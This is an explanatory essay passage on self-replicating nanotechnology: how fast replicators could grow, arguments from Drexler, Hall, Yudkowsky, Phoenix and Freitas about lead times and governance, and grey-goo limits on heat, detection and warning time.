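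Phoenix thought the amount of warning would depend on who did the work. If hobbyists and academics developed the technology openly, starting with DNA, a stage in which machines could build only microscopic objects might last five to ten years. A secret government programme might finish in as few as ten years and give no warning. Outsiders could not rely on noticing that leading scientists had stopped publishing, since the programme could hire less prominent ones. Phoenix had come to think the open route was safer, reversing his earlier position.

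### Hall's replication model

The fastest growth model in this debate comes from Hall, in *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, the paper that also describes his system of specialised machines. Hall began with the simplest replicator he thought plausible, a robot arm that receives its instructions by broadcast. It has ten million atoms, takes 10,000 steps to place each atom, and performs a million steps per second. It therefore copies itself in

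$$\frac{10^7 \times 10^4}{10^6} = 10^5 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 28 hours. Each arm places 100 atoms per second. Hall defined large-scale production as 10^20 atoms per second, which for carbon is about two milligrams. That would require 10^18 arms, which a single arm could become in 60 generations, or 69 days.

Phoenix's series involves nearly as many doublings as Hall's, but with a 28-hour cycle it would take most of a year. Hall's arms double in one generation, while Phoenix's larger factories need five cycles per doubling because he included the walls, computers and spares they also have to make.

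Hall then showed that simple copying is a slow way to grow. At the other extreme, he described a system of about 100 specialised assembly lines with two trillion atoms, which could copy itself in two milliseconds. It is 200,000 times larger than the arm, so a single arm would need more than 600 years to build one. A large population of arms could do the job quickly, but it takes time to grow the population. If the arms double *k* times and then all work on the new system, the total time is

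$$T = g\left(k + \frac{R}{2^k}\right)$$

where *g* is the time an arm takes to copy itself and *R* is the size of the new system divided by the size of an arm. The total is shortest when $2^k = R \ln 2$. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, the arms should stop copying themselves when their combined size reaches 69% of the size of the system they are going to build.

With *R* at 200,000, the best plan is 17 doublings followed by about one and a half generations of construction. This takes 21 days, compared with 69 for the arms alone. The new system then needs 17 doublings of its own to reach large-scale production, which take 34 milliseconds.

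A series of intermediate designs does better still. Hall supposed that each design is 5.8 times larger than the one before and copies itself twice as fast. By the 69% rule, each machine should double twice and then the four machines should build the next design. The first design takes about 100 hours to produce the second, the second takes 50 hours to produce the third, and so on:

$$100 + 50 + 25 + \dots < 200 \text{ hours}$$

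The series finishes in just over eight days however many designs there are, though Hall gives the limit as a week and a half. He called this "Zeno's Factory", after the Greek philosopher whose runner covers half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on.

Energy needs would eventually stop the series, as Hall recognised. By about the 25th design, the machine copies itself in a few milliseconds but weighs around 400 grams. At Phoenix's energy requirement, it would draw some 35 gigawatts while copying itself, the output of 35 large power stations. The limit would hardly change the schedule, though, because the first three steps take 175 of the 200 hours.

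Design is a much more serious limit. The machines would finish the last 20 or so steps within hours, so every design in the series would have to be ready almost from the start. Hall concluded that construction would really take as long as people need to design all the replicators. Freitas and Merkle repeat this point in their review of his model, and also note that Hall's machines work inside a framework that carries power and signals and becomes part of the product, which seems to restrict what the system can make.

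The model explains how Hall could defend a slow phase of decades and also expect a very short fast one. In his 2009 exchange with Anissimov for the Foresight Institute, he advised anyone with two nanofactories to use them to build one twice as large and complex. The new one would have room for more specialised production lines and work faster than the old two combined. If the owner kept doing this, total size would grow exponentially while the time per generation shrank exponentially, so a graph of output would approach a vertical line at a fixed date. This growth underlies his guess that a factory as complex as Anissimov's would be within a month of replacing the Earth's infrastructure.

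Hall called the month a "ballpark estimate" that allowed for resources, the speed of light and, above all, the supply of designs. It looks too short for the whole Earth. Making one tonne of products per person in a month, at Phoenix's figure for energy use, would take nearly 80 times as much power as humanity now uses. Phoenix thought specialised mills could reduce the energy use by orders of magnitude, but even a hundredfold reduction would leave a demand of nearly 80% of humanity's current power use. An attacker would need much less than a tonne per person, so the energy limit would not make weapons controllable.

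### A group that makes its own supplies

Fast copying is most dangerous if only one group has it. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, considered whether one group could pull away from the rest of the world. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, yet no country or company has turned an early lead into lasting dominance. Yudkowsky argued that this is because computer makers depend on suppliers. A company with better software still buys its chips and electricity from others, and its improvements do not make those supplies better or cheaper.

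A nanofactory might end this dependence on trade with the outside world. Atoms of a given kind are identical, so the environment is full of perfectly made parts, and a factory that can build solar cells can also power itself. The group that owns it would keep the benefit of every improvement and could use each one to make the next, so its lead would compound.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a thought experiment. Someone given a modern computer and its software in 1950 probably could not use them to take over the world, because the computer could not make more chips. But someone given a nanofactory with a library of finished designs might.

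At Phoenix's doubling time of 15 hours, a group that starts one week early would have more than 2,000 times as many factories as its rival, provided it can power them. If two groups started together but one worked 50% faster, its factories would double every ten hours, and after five days it would have 16 times as many as the other. If the support equipment stretched the doubling time to a week, a week's head start would give only a twofold lead. Gallagher's objection about cooling plants therefore affects the military balance as well as the schedule.

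Yudkowsky also expected races to become less stable, even between evenly matched competitors. Today, a laboratory's announcement of a 50% better battery changes little, because someone still has to build a plant to manufacture it. If armies could rebuild their weapons within minutes, governments would have to treat every such announcement as a possible military crisis.

The slow phase might end in war before anyone has a nanofactory to control. Yudkowsky asked what would happen to nuclear deterrence if American intelligence reported that Russia would have self-copying nanotechnology within a year. Phoenix raised a similar concern in a 2014 conversation with GiveWell. He thought attack would be much easier than defence, and that weapons would change too quickly for governments to rely on the calculations that have deterred nuclear war. A government might therefore attack a rival's industry,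 or impose very intrusive surveillance on it, to stop the rival from developing the technology first.

Yudkowsky was not confident that any of this would happen. He suggested that machines might make 25%, 50%, 90% and then 99% of their own parts, so that by the time one country's machines could make all of them, other countries would be close behind. Those countries would still have nuclear missiles, which would deter attacks with crude nanotechnology. He was willing to believe in a gradual path on which no state or company gained a sudden advantage, but he warned that this scenario also depended on many details that could go wrong.

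He also conceded that a group with self-copying machines would not automatically have weapons. It would still have to design bombs, surveillance devices or some other means of governing everyone else, which would take a lot of engineering. Unless finished designs were already available, a lead of one week might be far too short. This weakens the calculation above, because having 2,000 times as many factories is of little military use to a group without designs for them to build.

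Yudkowsky's main argument for a gradual path was that complicated designs are hard to get working. He found the assumptions in Drexler's *Nanosystems* properly cautious except on debugging, where Drexler assumed that components fail visibly, immediately and without side effects. Programmers control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of them to make software do what people want. Hall and Yudkowsky expected very different things from the fast phase, but both thought that design could slow it more than manufacturing would.

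Automated design would weaken this reassurance. Yudkowsky imagined emulated human researchers running on molecular computers at 10,000 times human speed, which would do a year's work in less than an hour. He used this to illustrate how unstable a race could become and did not expect it to happen that way. The Foresight Institute describes machine systems that could design nanofactory products thousands of times faster than teams of human engineers, and expects progress in nanotechnology and AI to speed each other up. Anissimov, in *Building the Everything Machine*, thought the most direct route to nanofactories might be to create a smarter-than-human intelligence first. In that case, designs for something like Zeno's Factory could be ready before the first fabricator, leaving little of the design delay that Hall and Yudkowsky expected.

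## The case that the window must be created deliberately

If automated design removed most of the delay that Hall and Yudkowsky expected, the only time left for control would be time people had arranged beforehand. Drexler planned for this case in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He thought that nobody could stop the technology, and that the safest course was for a trustworthy group to develop it first, with a long enough lead to be careful.

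### The leading force

Drexler expected the first power with working assemblers (his term for fabricators) to gain a "temporary but overwhelming military advantage". Its assemblers could copy themselves and then build as much military hardware as it wanted, and automated engineering systems could design that hardware. He imagined these systems working a million times faster than human engineers, so a day of their work would equal about 2,700 years of ours.

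For this reason he did not believe in a balance of power. In the past, a country could be several years behind in technology and still roughly match its rivals, but he thought a lag of one day could be fatal with swift replicators or advanced AI. If copying were slower, most of the danger would come from automated design. With the 15-hour doubling time of Phoenix's nanofactory, for example, a day's lead gives only about three times as many factories.

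Drexler considered and rejected the alternatives. A popular movement can ban research only where the people hold power, so even if it succeeded, it would leave a more repressive state in the lead. A worldwide ban needs a line that everyone can recognise. Nuclear weapons have one because they require certain isotopes of rare metals, but ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical or commercial rewards. Inspectors can also find a reactor much more easily than a microscopic replicator. Enforcing a ban by conquest would require one power to occupy countries with nuclear weapons.

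A secret crash programme by the democracies seemed no safer to Drexler. Too many people would work on it for too many years for it to stay hidden from the Soviet Union, whose leaders might attack while they still could. Sharing everything with the Soviet Union would create a balance, but he compared that balance to two gunmen with weapons drawn, either of whom can end the threat by shooting first.

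He therefore wanted the democracies to keep a comfortable lead, because he thought they might panic if they feared losing the race. He also wanted them to work through institutions as open as the task allowed, offer the Soviet Union a part in the work, and avoid threatening any government's control of its own territory. He presumed that if they were also strong, their opponents would see no advantage in attacking.

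### Sealed laboratories and active shields

The leading group would use its lead to gain more time. Engineers and hobbyists could build and test whatever they liked in sealed laboratories that no replicator could escape. After a public safety review, "limited assemblers" programmed to make only certain products would supply the useful inventions to everyone else. People would encounter dangerous designs while they were still contained, and would have a pause before anything was released.

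The group could also destroy the records of how it made the first assemblers. Drexler expected those assemblers to be built by specially designed protein machines, which would be obsolete as soon as assemblers could build something better. Losing the protein designs would therefore not slow the group, but Drexler thought it would delay rivals, who would have to develop their own. Stopping independent development permanently would take policing "on a totalitarian scale", which he considered about as dangerous as the technology.

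During the delay, the group would develop active shields, automated defences that attack dangerous replicators somewhat as white blood cells attack germs. Teams would compete inside sealed laboratories, some designing threats and others defences, and would then test the best shields in Earthlike environments in space. Drexler drew confidence from biology, where cells have defended themselves against viruses for a billion years. Defenders usually have prepared positions, local knowledge and larger stocks. He admitted that such defences also fail often, a serious weakness if a single failure could be catastrophic.

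The shields would also need weak opponents. Drexler expected the shields to face only what attackers could gather in secret inside the protected territory, much as police face criminals. This is true only if no hostile state has assemblers, and he wrote that the leader would probably use its strength to keep opponents from catching up. Keeping them from catching up is hard to reconcile with leaving every government in control of its own territory, where it could build assemblers. Intervening would give the leader's rivals a reason to strike first, but if the leader held back, its shields might one day have to withstand the resources of a whole state.

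Drexler gave the example of an automated defence in space that would threaten nobody. It would fire only at massive flights of missiles, whichever side launched them, and other countries could inspect its key components. Its builders could limit it this narrowly because a thousand missiles taking off at once are easy to recognise. But a shield against nanotechnology would have to recognise anything an intelligent enemy might design, so its builders could not limit it as narrowly, and rivals would have more reason to fear it.

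### Fixed factories and what they leave unsolved

In 1986, Drexler warned of dangers that included tiny replicators loose in the environment. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), he and Phoenix argued that manufacturers do not need to build such replicators. Freitas (2006), in *Molecular Manufacturing*, quotes their description of factories whose machinery cannot move about, live on natural resources or evolve through small mutations.

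Freitas also quotes the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's list of functions that a grey-goo device would have to combine in one small package: moving, protecting itself with a shell, carrying its own blueprints and a computer to read them, turning random chemicals into feedstock, and fabricating copies. A fabricator fastened inside a factory can only fabricate, and it stops working when removed.

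This design nearly eliminates the risk of accidental release. But it doesn't change the fast phase, because fixed factories can still build more factories, as the word "exponential" in the title implies.

The factories could also make weapons. Phoenix and Drexler thought weapons would be easier to build than runaway replicators and more likely to attract investment, so they wanted people to consider the danger in the context of military competition and arms control. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that talk of runaway machines had diverted attention from strategic competition.

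To limit misuse, someone has to restrict what nanofactories can make. *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (Phoenix and Treder, 2003) described a household nanofactory the size of a microwave oven that would build only designs with a cryptographic signature from a central library. It could stay permanently connected to a central controller, which would track its location, detect any attempt to open it, and be able to shut it down if a flaw were found in that model. A factory that lost its connection would disable itself for good.

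Inventors would work with ready-made blocks about 1,000 atoms on a side. A block could contain a motor or a computer but no machinery for mechanosynthesis, so nobody could arrange the blocks into a new kind of nanofactory. Software could then approve many designs without a human reviewer.

Phoenix and Treder wanted this first nanofactory to be widely available because unmet demand would almost guarantee an uncontrollable black market, and a second development project would be far easier than the first. But wide release also gives more people a chance to tamper. With the 200 million factories in Anissimov's example, a one-in-a-million chance of a breach per factory per year would mean about 200 breaches a year. Anyone who succeeded could build an unrestricted factory and distribute copies. At a 15-hour doubling time, one such factory could become a thousand in about six days, and the central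 controller could not shut any of them down.

### Guidelines, bans and a world programme

Safe designs help only if developers use them. The Foresight Guidelines, drafted in 1999–2000, were meant to persuade developers to do so voluntarily, much as biologists had regulated their own work on recombinant DNA. Freitas and Merkle, who helped draft them, list the main rules. No artificial replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural environment. Developers should encrypt each replicator's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble it, and should build in safeguards such as an expiry date or dependence on an artificial "vitamin" not found in nature.

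Developers who complied might get cheaper insurance, while those who refused would, if possible, have worse access to intellectual property, technology and markets. Restricting access works only while compliant developers are ahead, because a government with its own fabricator has little need of their technology. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* recommends boundaries loose enough for legitimate work, since oppressive ones encourage people to work underground.

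The nanotechnology company Zyvex, which employed Freitas and Merkle, became the first corporate supporter in June 2000. Its chief executive wanted funding agencies, including military ones, to require a pledge of adherence. In 2003, the US House of Representatives passed a bill that called for a study, within six years, of safeguards such as encryption, defensive technology and limits on who could develop molecular manufacturing. The final law asked only for a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

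Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, proposed in 2000 that people give up developing such technologies altogether. According to the National Academies' *Emerging Technologies and Ethical Issues in Engineering* (2004), the environmentalist Bill McKibben and the political theorist Francis Fukuyama joined him in calling for a moratorium. Joy also distrusted defences, calling the idea of a shield against replicators "outlandishly dangerous".

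Freitas replied that attempts to block the research would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups working on defences. He quoted the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who pointed out that Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875 and that German missiles later bombarded London. The example is weak because the law Reynolds described applied to private experimenters, and the British government had almost 70 years to develop rockets itself.

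Freitas's argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a delay. If a moratorium slowed everyone equally, it would lengthen the slow phase, and people could use the extra years to design defences on paper or negotiate inspections. But it might slow careful groups more than reckless ones. Even Drexler, who considered blocking research a "deadly pseudo-solution", wanted activists to press for selective delays until defences were ready.

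In 2000, Freitas proposed an immediate international moratorium on building nonbiological replicators that forage for themselves, with an exception for software simulations. Under his proposal, governments would regulate other systems according to their risk, as they do in aviation, from kites to ballistic missiles. This ban would be easier to define than Joy's but would not stop a licensed factory from making weapons. By late 2003, Joy had moved closer to Drexler's position and wanted to "give the good guys a head start".

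The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology preferred no race at all. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Public Interest Report* (2003), Phoenix suggested the safest course might be a single international programme to develop the technology, distribute it widely and keep tight technical limits on its use. He thought an international administration might take more than a decade to design, fund and create. Treder, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *CRN issues call for global administration of MNT*, thought it might take as long as twenty years.

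Phoenix expected a working nanofactory to follow the first assembler, perhaps in well under a year. Governments would therefore have to start at least nine years before the first assembler by his estimate, and up to nineteen years before it by Treder's, without knowing how close anyone was to building one.

Delay would also bring in more rivals. Phoenix estimated in 2003 that a development programme might cost billions of dollars, but that ten years later $100 million might be enough, which many companies and countries could afford. Competitors would then become able to develop the technology without an international body during the decade spent setting one up, and Phoenix thought a country with an established programme would be less likely to join. The cost forecast has proved too optimistic, and even Treder's twenty years, counted from 2003, would be over by now.

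A world body would also have enormous power. Treder wanted to prevent any nation, bloc or corporation from gaining a monopoly, but whoever ran the central controller would decide what every factory could make and could switch off any of them. A single world authority that could impose the serious copying restrictions Anissimov had in mind would have similar power.

The proposals affect different ends of the window and fail in different ways:

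| Measure | Effect on the window | Time or lead it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed laboratories | Opens earlier, because people see dangerous designs before release | Laboratories ready when the first assemblers work | Someone builds assemblers outside them |
| Destroying the records | Closes later, because rivals have to find their own way | Planning before the first assembler | A rival steals the designs or takes another route |
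| Active shields | Closes much later, perhaps never | About a year of automated design, then testing and installation | A state overwhelms the shields or attacks before they are ready |
| Restricted factories | Closes later, because owners can make only approved products | Restrictions in the first factory that anyone distributes | One owner gets round the controls |
| Foresight Guidelines | Opens earlier, because rules exist before the machines | A lead long enough to penalise those who refuse | A developer ignores them |
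| International programme | Closes later, because there are fewer rivals | Ten to twenty years of preparation | A major power stays out, or the authority abuses its power |
| Joy's relinquishment | Closes later, because the slow phase lasts longer | No lead, but compliance everywhere | One group works in secret |
| Freitas's targeted ban | Closes later, but only for free-living replicators | Agreement before anyone can build them | Someone breaks it, or uses a legal factory to make weapons |

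### Secrecy, verification and rivalry

A leading group may not get the time it needs. *Unbounding the Future*, a later book that Drexler co-wrote, contains a scenario in which Japan builds the first molecular manipulator, announces the results and keeps the methods secret. The secrecy hardly delays anyone. A French laboratory soon succeeds with a somewhat different approach, and an American military project follows a year later.

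None of the powers in the scenario is especially hostile at first. Commercial secrecy gradually turns into military secrecy, and war games on all sides show how a technologically superior power could strike first without much risk. Defences seem possible but would not be ready in time. The scenario is only an illustration, but it shows how Drexler's strategy could fail even without an aggressive dictator.

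A lead of one year would be too short for active shields even if design went perfectly. Drexler's year of automated engineering would take up the whole lead, and the group would still have to test its shields in space and install them around the world. Nuclear weapons took 49 months to spread from the first country to the second, according to the book. A lead of that length would leave about three years for testing and installation. Faster design systems would shorten the design stage but would speed up physical tests much less.

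Inspections might make a lead less necessary, but they would have to be extraordinarily thorough. Phoenix thought that once weapons or the systems that make them had spread, preventing guerrilla use would require searching every cubic millimetre or continuously monitoring whole populations. In a paper for a 1997 Foresight Institute conference, the physicist Mark Gubrud proposed combining arms control and verification with collective security and limited military forces. He warned that this system would need unprecedented cooperation and would tend to collapse if nations kept threatening each other. But he thought that relying on unilateral "peace through strength" put the world on course for another war, an objection that also applies to Drexler's plan.

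Drexler proposed joint development as a partial answer to the problem of verification. Checking an arms treaty would require each side's experts to inspect the other's laboratories so closely and constantly that the two sides might as well develop the technology together. Joint work would give them a shared goal and visible results, and it had a precedent in the joint space mission that the United States and the Soviet Union managed in the 1970s. He still thought they would need active shields, because equal access to the technology would not stop either side from striking first.

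*Unbounding the Future* develops this into a hopeful scenario. Researchers in Europe, Japan and the United States publish their methods, and the classified programmes fall behind because secrecy slows communication. Cooperation lets each country see what the others are doing. Together, the democracies have a decisive lead, and they use the export controls they developed in the Cold War to keep critical technology from dictatorships.

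This requires good relations before the breakthrough. It is also doubtful that secret programmes always fall behind, since the Manhattan Project was secret and produced the first atomic bomb. Open publication would shorten the lead over the dictatorships, because export controls work better on equipment than on published methods.

Phoenix and Treder proposed weakening the motive for rival programmes by giving everyone access to restricted factories. That could work with companies and with countries that mainly want cheap goods. It would do little to satisfy armies, which would want the products that the restrictions forbid. Phoenix expected militaries to develop the technology even if public pressure kept it out of consumer goods. He was more hopeful about misuse, and told Open Philanthropy (2014) that many dangerous uses of biotechnology had never been pursued. This is more reassuring about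 criminals and hobbyists than about governments in an arms race.

The leading group therefore has to choose between protecting its lead and calming its rivals. If it hides its methods and destroys its records, it stays ahead longer, but other governments have more reason to fear an attack. If it lets them inspect its laboratories, they may learn enough to catch up. Drexler argued, when discussing shields in space, that inspectors can learn what a machine does without learning how to make it. This is plausible for a missile interceptor, which takes a large industry to build, but less so for a nanofactory, because a rival with a crude one may need only a copy of the design.

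## How much warning a spreading replicator gives

Drexler's active shields would have to find a dangerous replicator while it was still rare. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) made a first attempt to calculate how much time they would have to do so. He considered grey goo that feeds on living matter, a scenario he called "global ecophagy".

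### Limits on speed

Freitas began with the fastest copying he considered plausible. The smallest self-sufficient machine might have about 70 million atoms, and its arms could place about a million per second, so it could copy itself in roughly 100 seconds. If nothing else slowed them, the descendants of one such machine would use up the carbon in all living things in about two hours.

They could not spread that fast from a single place. Machines drifting on the wind move at about ten metres per second and would need about a month to get around the world. More starting places would shorten this, to about six hours with 10,000 spread evenly over the Earth. Dispersal therefore slows an accidental release much more than a deliberate one.

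Shortages of chemical elements could also slow the machines. The designs Freitas examined contain up to 8% sulphur by weight, compared with 0.2% in the human body, which he used as a sample of living matter. Waiting for enough sulphur could make copying 41 times slower, increasing a copying time of 100 seconds to more than an hour. This limit is weak, though, because a different design might need less sulphur.

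Energy matters more, because living matter contains its own fuel (about 19 megajoules per kilogram in the case of wood), while machines that ate rock would have to run on sunlight. Freitas calculated that rock-eaters covering all the land would need about 2.6 years to equal the mass of life on Earth. Machines that ate living matter would also have a minimum speed, because forests and oceans would replace some of what they ate. To stay ahead of regrowth, they might have to consume at least 0.4% to 10% of all living matter each year.

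### Waste heat and the 20-month estimate

Freitas thought waste heat was the most restrictive physical limit. He assumed that building a kilogram of machines releases 100 megajoules, a figure he took from Drexler for designs that make no special effort to save energy. Converting all 5 × 10^15 kilograms of living matter would then release 5 × 10^23 joules. An Earth four degrees warmer than before would radiate about 10^16 watts more into space, so the heat could escape without further warming only if its release took

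$$\frac{5 \times 10^{23}\ \text{J}}{10^{16}\ \text{W}} = 5 \times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 19 months. Freitas rounded this to 20 months. He chose four degrees because he considered it close to the smallest rise that climatologists would detect immediately.

Faster growth releases the same heat in less time, so the planet gets hotter and the machines are easier to detect. At some point they would also boil or burn their food. Freitas's calculations for the last doubling of the population show the trade-off:

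| Rise in average temperature | At 100 MJ/kg | At 10 MJ/kg | At 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4°C | 19 months | 2 months | 14 hours |
| 19°C | 4 months | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 39°C | 6 weeks | 5 days | 1 hour |
| 92°C (water boils) | 12 days | 28 hours | 17 minutes |

Once the machines reach a heat limit, they can add only a fixed mass per second, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. In one of Freitas's examples, machines that copy themselves in 100 seconds reach the 19-degree limit with 17 doublings to go. The limit stretches the time for those doublings from less than half an hour to about seven months. The last doubling takes about half of that time.

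By the same rule, the four-degree case should take more than three years instead of 20 months. But both figures are probably too long. Freitas estimated that burning all living matter would release about 10^23 joules, a fifth of the heat in his calculation, and machines that run on biomass cannot release more energy than they take in. Sunlight makes no difference, because he already counted all of it as heat. Releasing 10^23 joules would take about four months at a four-degree rise and three weeks at 19 degrees. The biomass figure may also be too high, because Freitas assumed 1,100 billion tonnes of living carbon, while *Estimates for the Prebiotic Reaction Volume Necessary for the Origin of Life* uses a published figure of 550 billion. The lower figure would halve these times.

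### How much heat copying has to produce

The estimate also depends on the 100-megajoule figure. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, pointed out that this figure makes the machines less efficient than plants, for which Freitas gave 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon. At ten megajoules, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks.

Robert Bradbury, who had commented on drafts of the paper, replied in *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000) that early nanotechnology would be less efficient than biology, which has had billions of years to improve. He expected efficient machines to be slow and knew of no evidence that they could also be fast.

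Bacteria provide some evidence. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, derived a minimum for the heat *Q* that a dividing cell must release:

$$Q \ge kT\left[2n \ln\left(\frac{n\,\tau_{\text{decay}}}{\tau_{\text{copy}}}\right) - \Delta S\right]$$

Here *n* is the number of bonds joining the amino acids in the cell's proteins, $\tau_{\text{decay}}$ is how long such a bond typically lasts, $\tau_{\text{copy}}$ is the time the cell takes to divide, Δ*S* is the change in internal entropy and *kT* is the thermal energy at temperature *T*. Copying must be hard to reverse. A cell that divides quickly into durable copies is very unlikely to turn back into food, and the laws of thermodynamics require it to release heat to make division this hard to reverse.

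For the bacterium *E. coli*, dividing every 20 minutes, the minimum heat release is about two megajoules per kilogram of dry mass, and the real cell releases about five. Copying can therefore be fast and release fairly little heat, at least for a cell in a rich broth that supplies ready-made amino acids. A machine that had to break down wood would probably need to release more. More durable machines would also have a higher minimum.

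Speed hardly affects the minimum because it appears inside a logarithm. If *E. coli* could divide in 100 seconds, the main term would rise by only about 7%. The heat released per second, however, rises steeply with speed. Freitas's trade-off therefore still holds, but his figure of 100 megajoules is an engineering assumption, and real machines might release much less.

### Local detection

Finney's main objection was that people would notice the damage long before the whole planet had warmed by four degrees. Bradbury agreed, and said the paper was meant to set general limits. The global average temperature would reveal the problem late. If copying releases 100 megajoules per kilogram, machines that copy themselves in 100 seconds would have to weigh about ten million tonnes in total before they could warm the Earth that much. A single tonne of them would already give off a gigawatt of heat,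 about as much power as a large power station generates.

Suppose that monitors can find any unexplained heat source of one gigawatt. They would detect machines that double every 100 seconds when their total mass reached one tonne. That would leave about 40 doublings, or little more than an hour, before the machines had used up the carbon in all living things. Machines that doubled once a day would weigh about 860 tonnes before they gave off as much heat, but people would still have 30 doublings, or a month, to respond.

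In practice, the fast machines would also be limited within that hour by overheating their surroundings and by the wind, which would carry them only about 36 kilometres. Defenders who arrived within the hour would face a regional disaster, but after a day the machines could be more than 800 kilometres away. The time the machines take to travel could therefore give defenders longer to respond than the doubling rate alone would allow, if the machines started in one place and the defenders were nearby.

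Participants disagreed about how good the monitoring would have to be. In another message, Bradbury said that existing sensors could detect very small hot spots. Eugene Leitl (2000), writing under the same title, thought people would need sensors and the means to respond throughout the landscape. Freitas had recommended infrared satellites and, as the technology advanced, direct sampling of land, sea and air.

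Heat may also be a poor measure of the damage. Peter McCluskey (2000) argued in *New paper on Grey Goo problem* that destruction could outpace the waste heat. He added that early detection has often failed to prevent major harm, for instance from AIDS, wildfires and invasions.

Like Drexler, Freitas thought prepared defenders would have the advantage, at least while the replicators were still multiplying. The defenders could concentrate on attacking, and destroying a complicated machine takes less effort than building one. His most ambitious proposal was a permanent force of 10^21 microscopic monitors that would use about ten gigawatts in total and visit every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year.

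Finney objected that such a system would be among the most sophisticated uses of nanotechnology imaginable, whereas the replicators in the same paper were less efficient than green plants. He wrote that grey goo could have destroyed the world ten times over by the time anyone had built the system. Bradbury replied that monitoring could begin with current instruments for detecting heat and gases and become more sophisticated as the threat did. This answers the objection about detection, but not about removing replicators, which those instruments cannot do.

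### Two thresholds for airborne replicators

Freitas's example of airborne replicators, which he called "grey dust", shows how much a better detector helps. These machines would take carbon from the air and energy from sunlight. Their number would grow exponentially until they could cover the whole sky once, at a total mass of about 370 million tonnes. Growth would then become steady, because additional machines would only shade each other.

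Freitas assumed that the population would grow by a factor of 2.72 every 2,750 seconds, which means a doubling time of about 32 minutes. The warning-time formula, $t = T \log_2(1/f)$, then gives the time between detection and full cover:

| What people detect | Share of the full population | Mass in the air | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight dims by 1% | One hundredth | 3.7 million tonnes | 3.5 hours |
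| Sensitive dust monitors find the particles | One hundred-millionth | 3.7 tonnes | 14 hours |

The second method is a million times more sensitive but adds only ten and a half hours of warning. It is also hard to achieve, because at that threshold each cubic metre of air would contain only about five replicators. Chip factories can measure particles at about that density in their clean rooms, but quiet country air contains some 20 million ordinary dust particles per cubic metre. Freitas acknowledged that monitors would need to distinguish replicators from dust.

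As a defence, he proposed dropping robots that could not copy themselves, each carrying a piece of very fine net. Together the pieces would cover the Earth and sweep the atmosphere once in about 24 hours. The robots and nets would weigh 88,000 tonnes and be stored at a million sites. Even if every robot started at the moment of detection, the first sweep would end about ten hours after the replicators covered the sky. Bradbury expected a prepared defence to take days to weeks to deploy. He also said that if people did not take the threat seriously, even 20 months would make little difference.

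Freitas calculated that 10,000 times as much net could filter the atmosphere in 15 minutes, but someone would have to make and store 44 million tonnes of it beforehand. If the defence needs a week, even the sensitive monitors would give enough warning only against replicators that take more than six hours to double.

Freitas estimated that after this time ran out, the replicators would need another 72 days to use up the carbon in the air. Defenders could still stop them during those weeks and prevent the loss of all life, though the sky would already be darkened. The calculation ignores the time the replicators would need to spread, so a cloud that started in one place would become dense there much earlier than these figures suggest.

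### Why large machines leave more time

Larger replicators usually take longer to copy themselves. Freitas and Merkle compared 126 biological species with nine real or proposed machines, covering almost 20 orders of magnitude in mass, and found the trend

$$t = 1.78 \times 10^{7}\, M^{1/4}$$

where *t* is the copying time in seconds and *M* is the mass in kilograms. A machine 16 times heavier takes about twice as long. In living things, the likely reason is that large bodies need more time to gather resources and grow.

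The table below compares some proposed machines with the trend. The last column gives the warning time if people detect the machines at one millionth of a dangerous quantity, 20 doublings before they reach it.

| Machine | Mass | Proposed copying time | Time on the trend | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's smallest replicator | 1.7 × 10^-18 kg | 100 seconds | 11 minutes | 33 minutes |
| Anissimov's nanofactory | 10 kg | 15 hours | 1 year | 12 days |
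| "Auxon", a self-copying machine proposed by Lackner and Wendt | 20 kg | 4.6 months | 14 months | 8 years |
| NASA's lunar factory | 100 tonnes | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| Freitas's space probe | 443 tonnes | 54 years | 15 years | 1,070 years |

The trend is only a rough guide. The lunar factory would be ten times faster than the trend predicts, and the probe nearly four times slower. Most of the data come from animals, plants and microbes. Freitas and Merkle note that copying time also depends on complexity, the number of parts and how much processing the raw materials need. For example, a Lego robot that assembles a copy of itself from ready-made parts is far quicker than its mass suggests. Freitas and Merkle also report that, for machines of a given design, geometry alone would make copying time grow with the cube root of mass, which is slightly steeper than the trend.

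The nanofactory departs most from the trend. It has half the mass of the auxon but would copy itself more than 200 times faster, because its fabricators would work in parallel. So the size of the working parts affects copying speed more than the size of the whole factory does. Freitas and Merkle therefore apply their forecast of months or years only to large replicators that do not use nanoscale manufacturing.

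For ordinary industrial machinery, they estimate that a millionfold expansion would take 2 to 20 years. For nanoscale replicators that copy themselves in 1,000 seconds, they give 2.5 days, but this seems to be an arithmetic error. A millionfold expansion takes about twenty doublings, which at 1,000 seconds each is 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours.

The first self-copying machines may well be large ones. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) describes large-scale self-replicating probes as more feasible with current human capabilities than the alternatives. An industry built on such large machines would give governments years to react, and inspectors could hardly miss a 100-tonne factory. Freitas and Merkle doubted that investors would pay for years of growth before any useful output. A government might, and a robot industry run by AI could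 shorten the wait, but in either case growth would still take months or years unless the machines became much faster.

### Measurements that would settle the question

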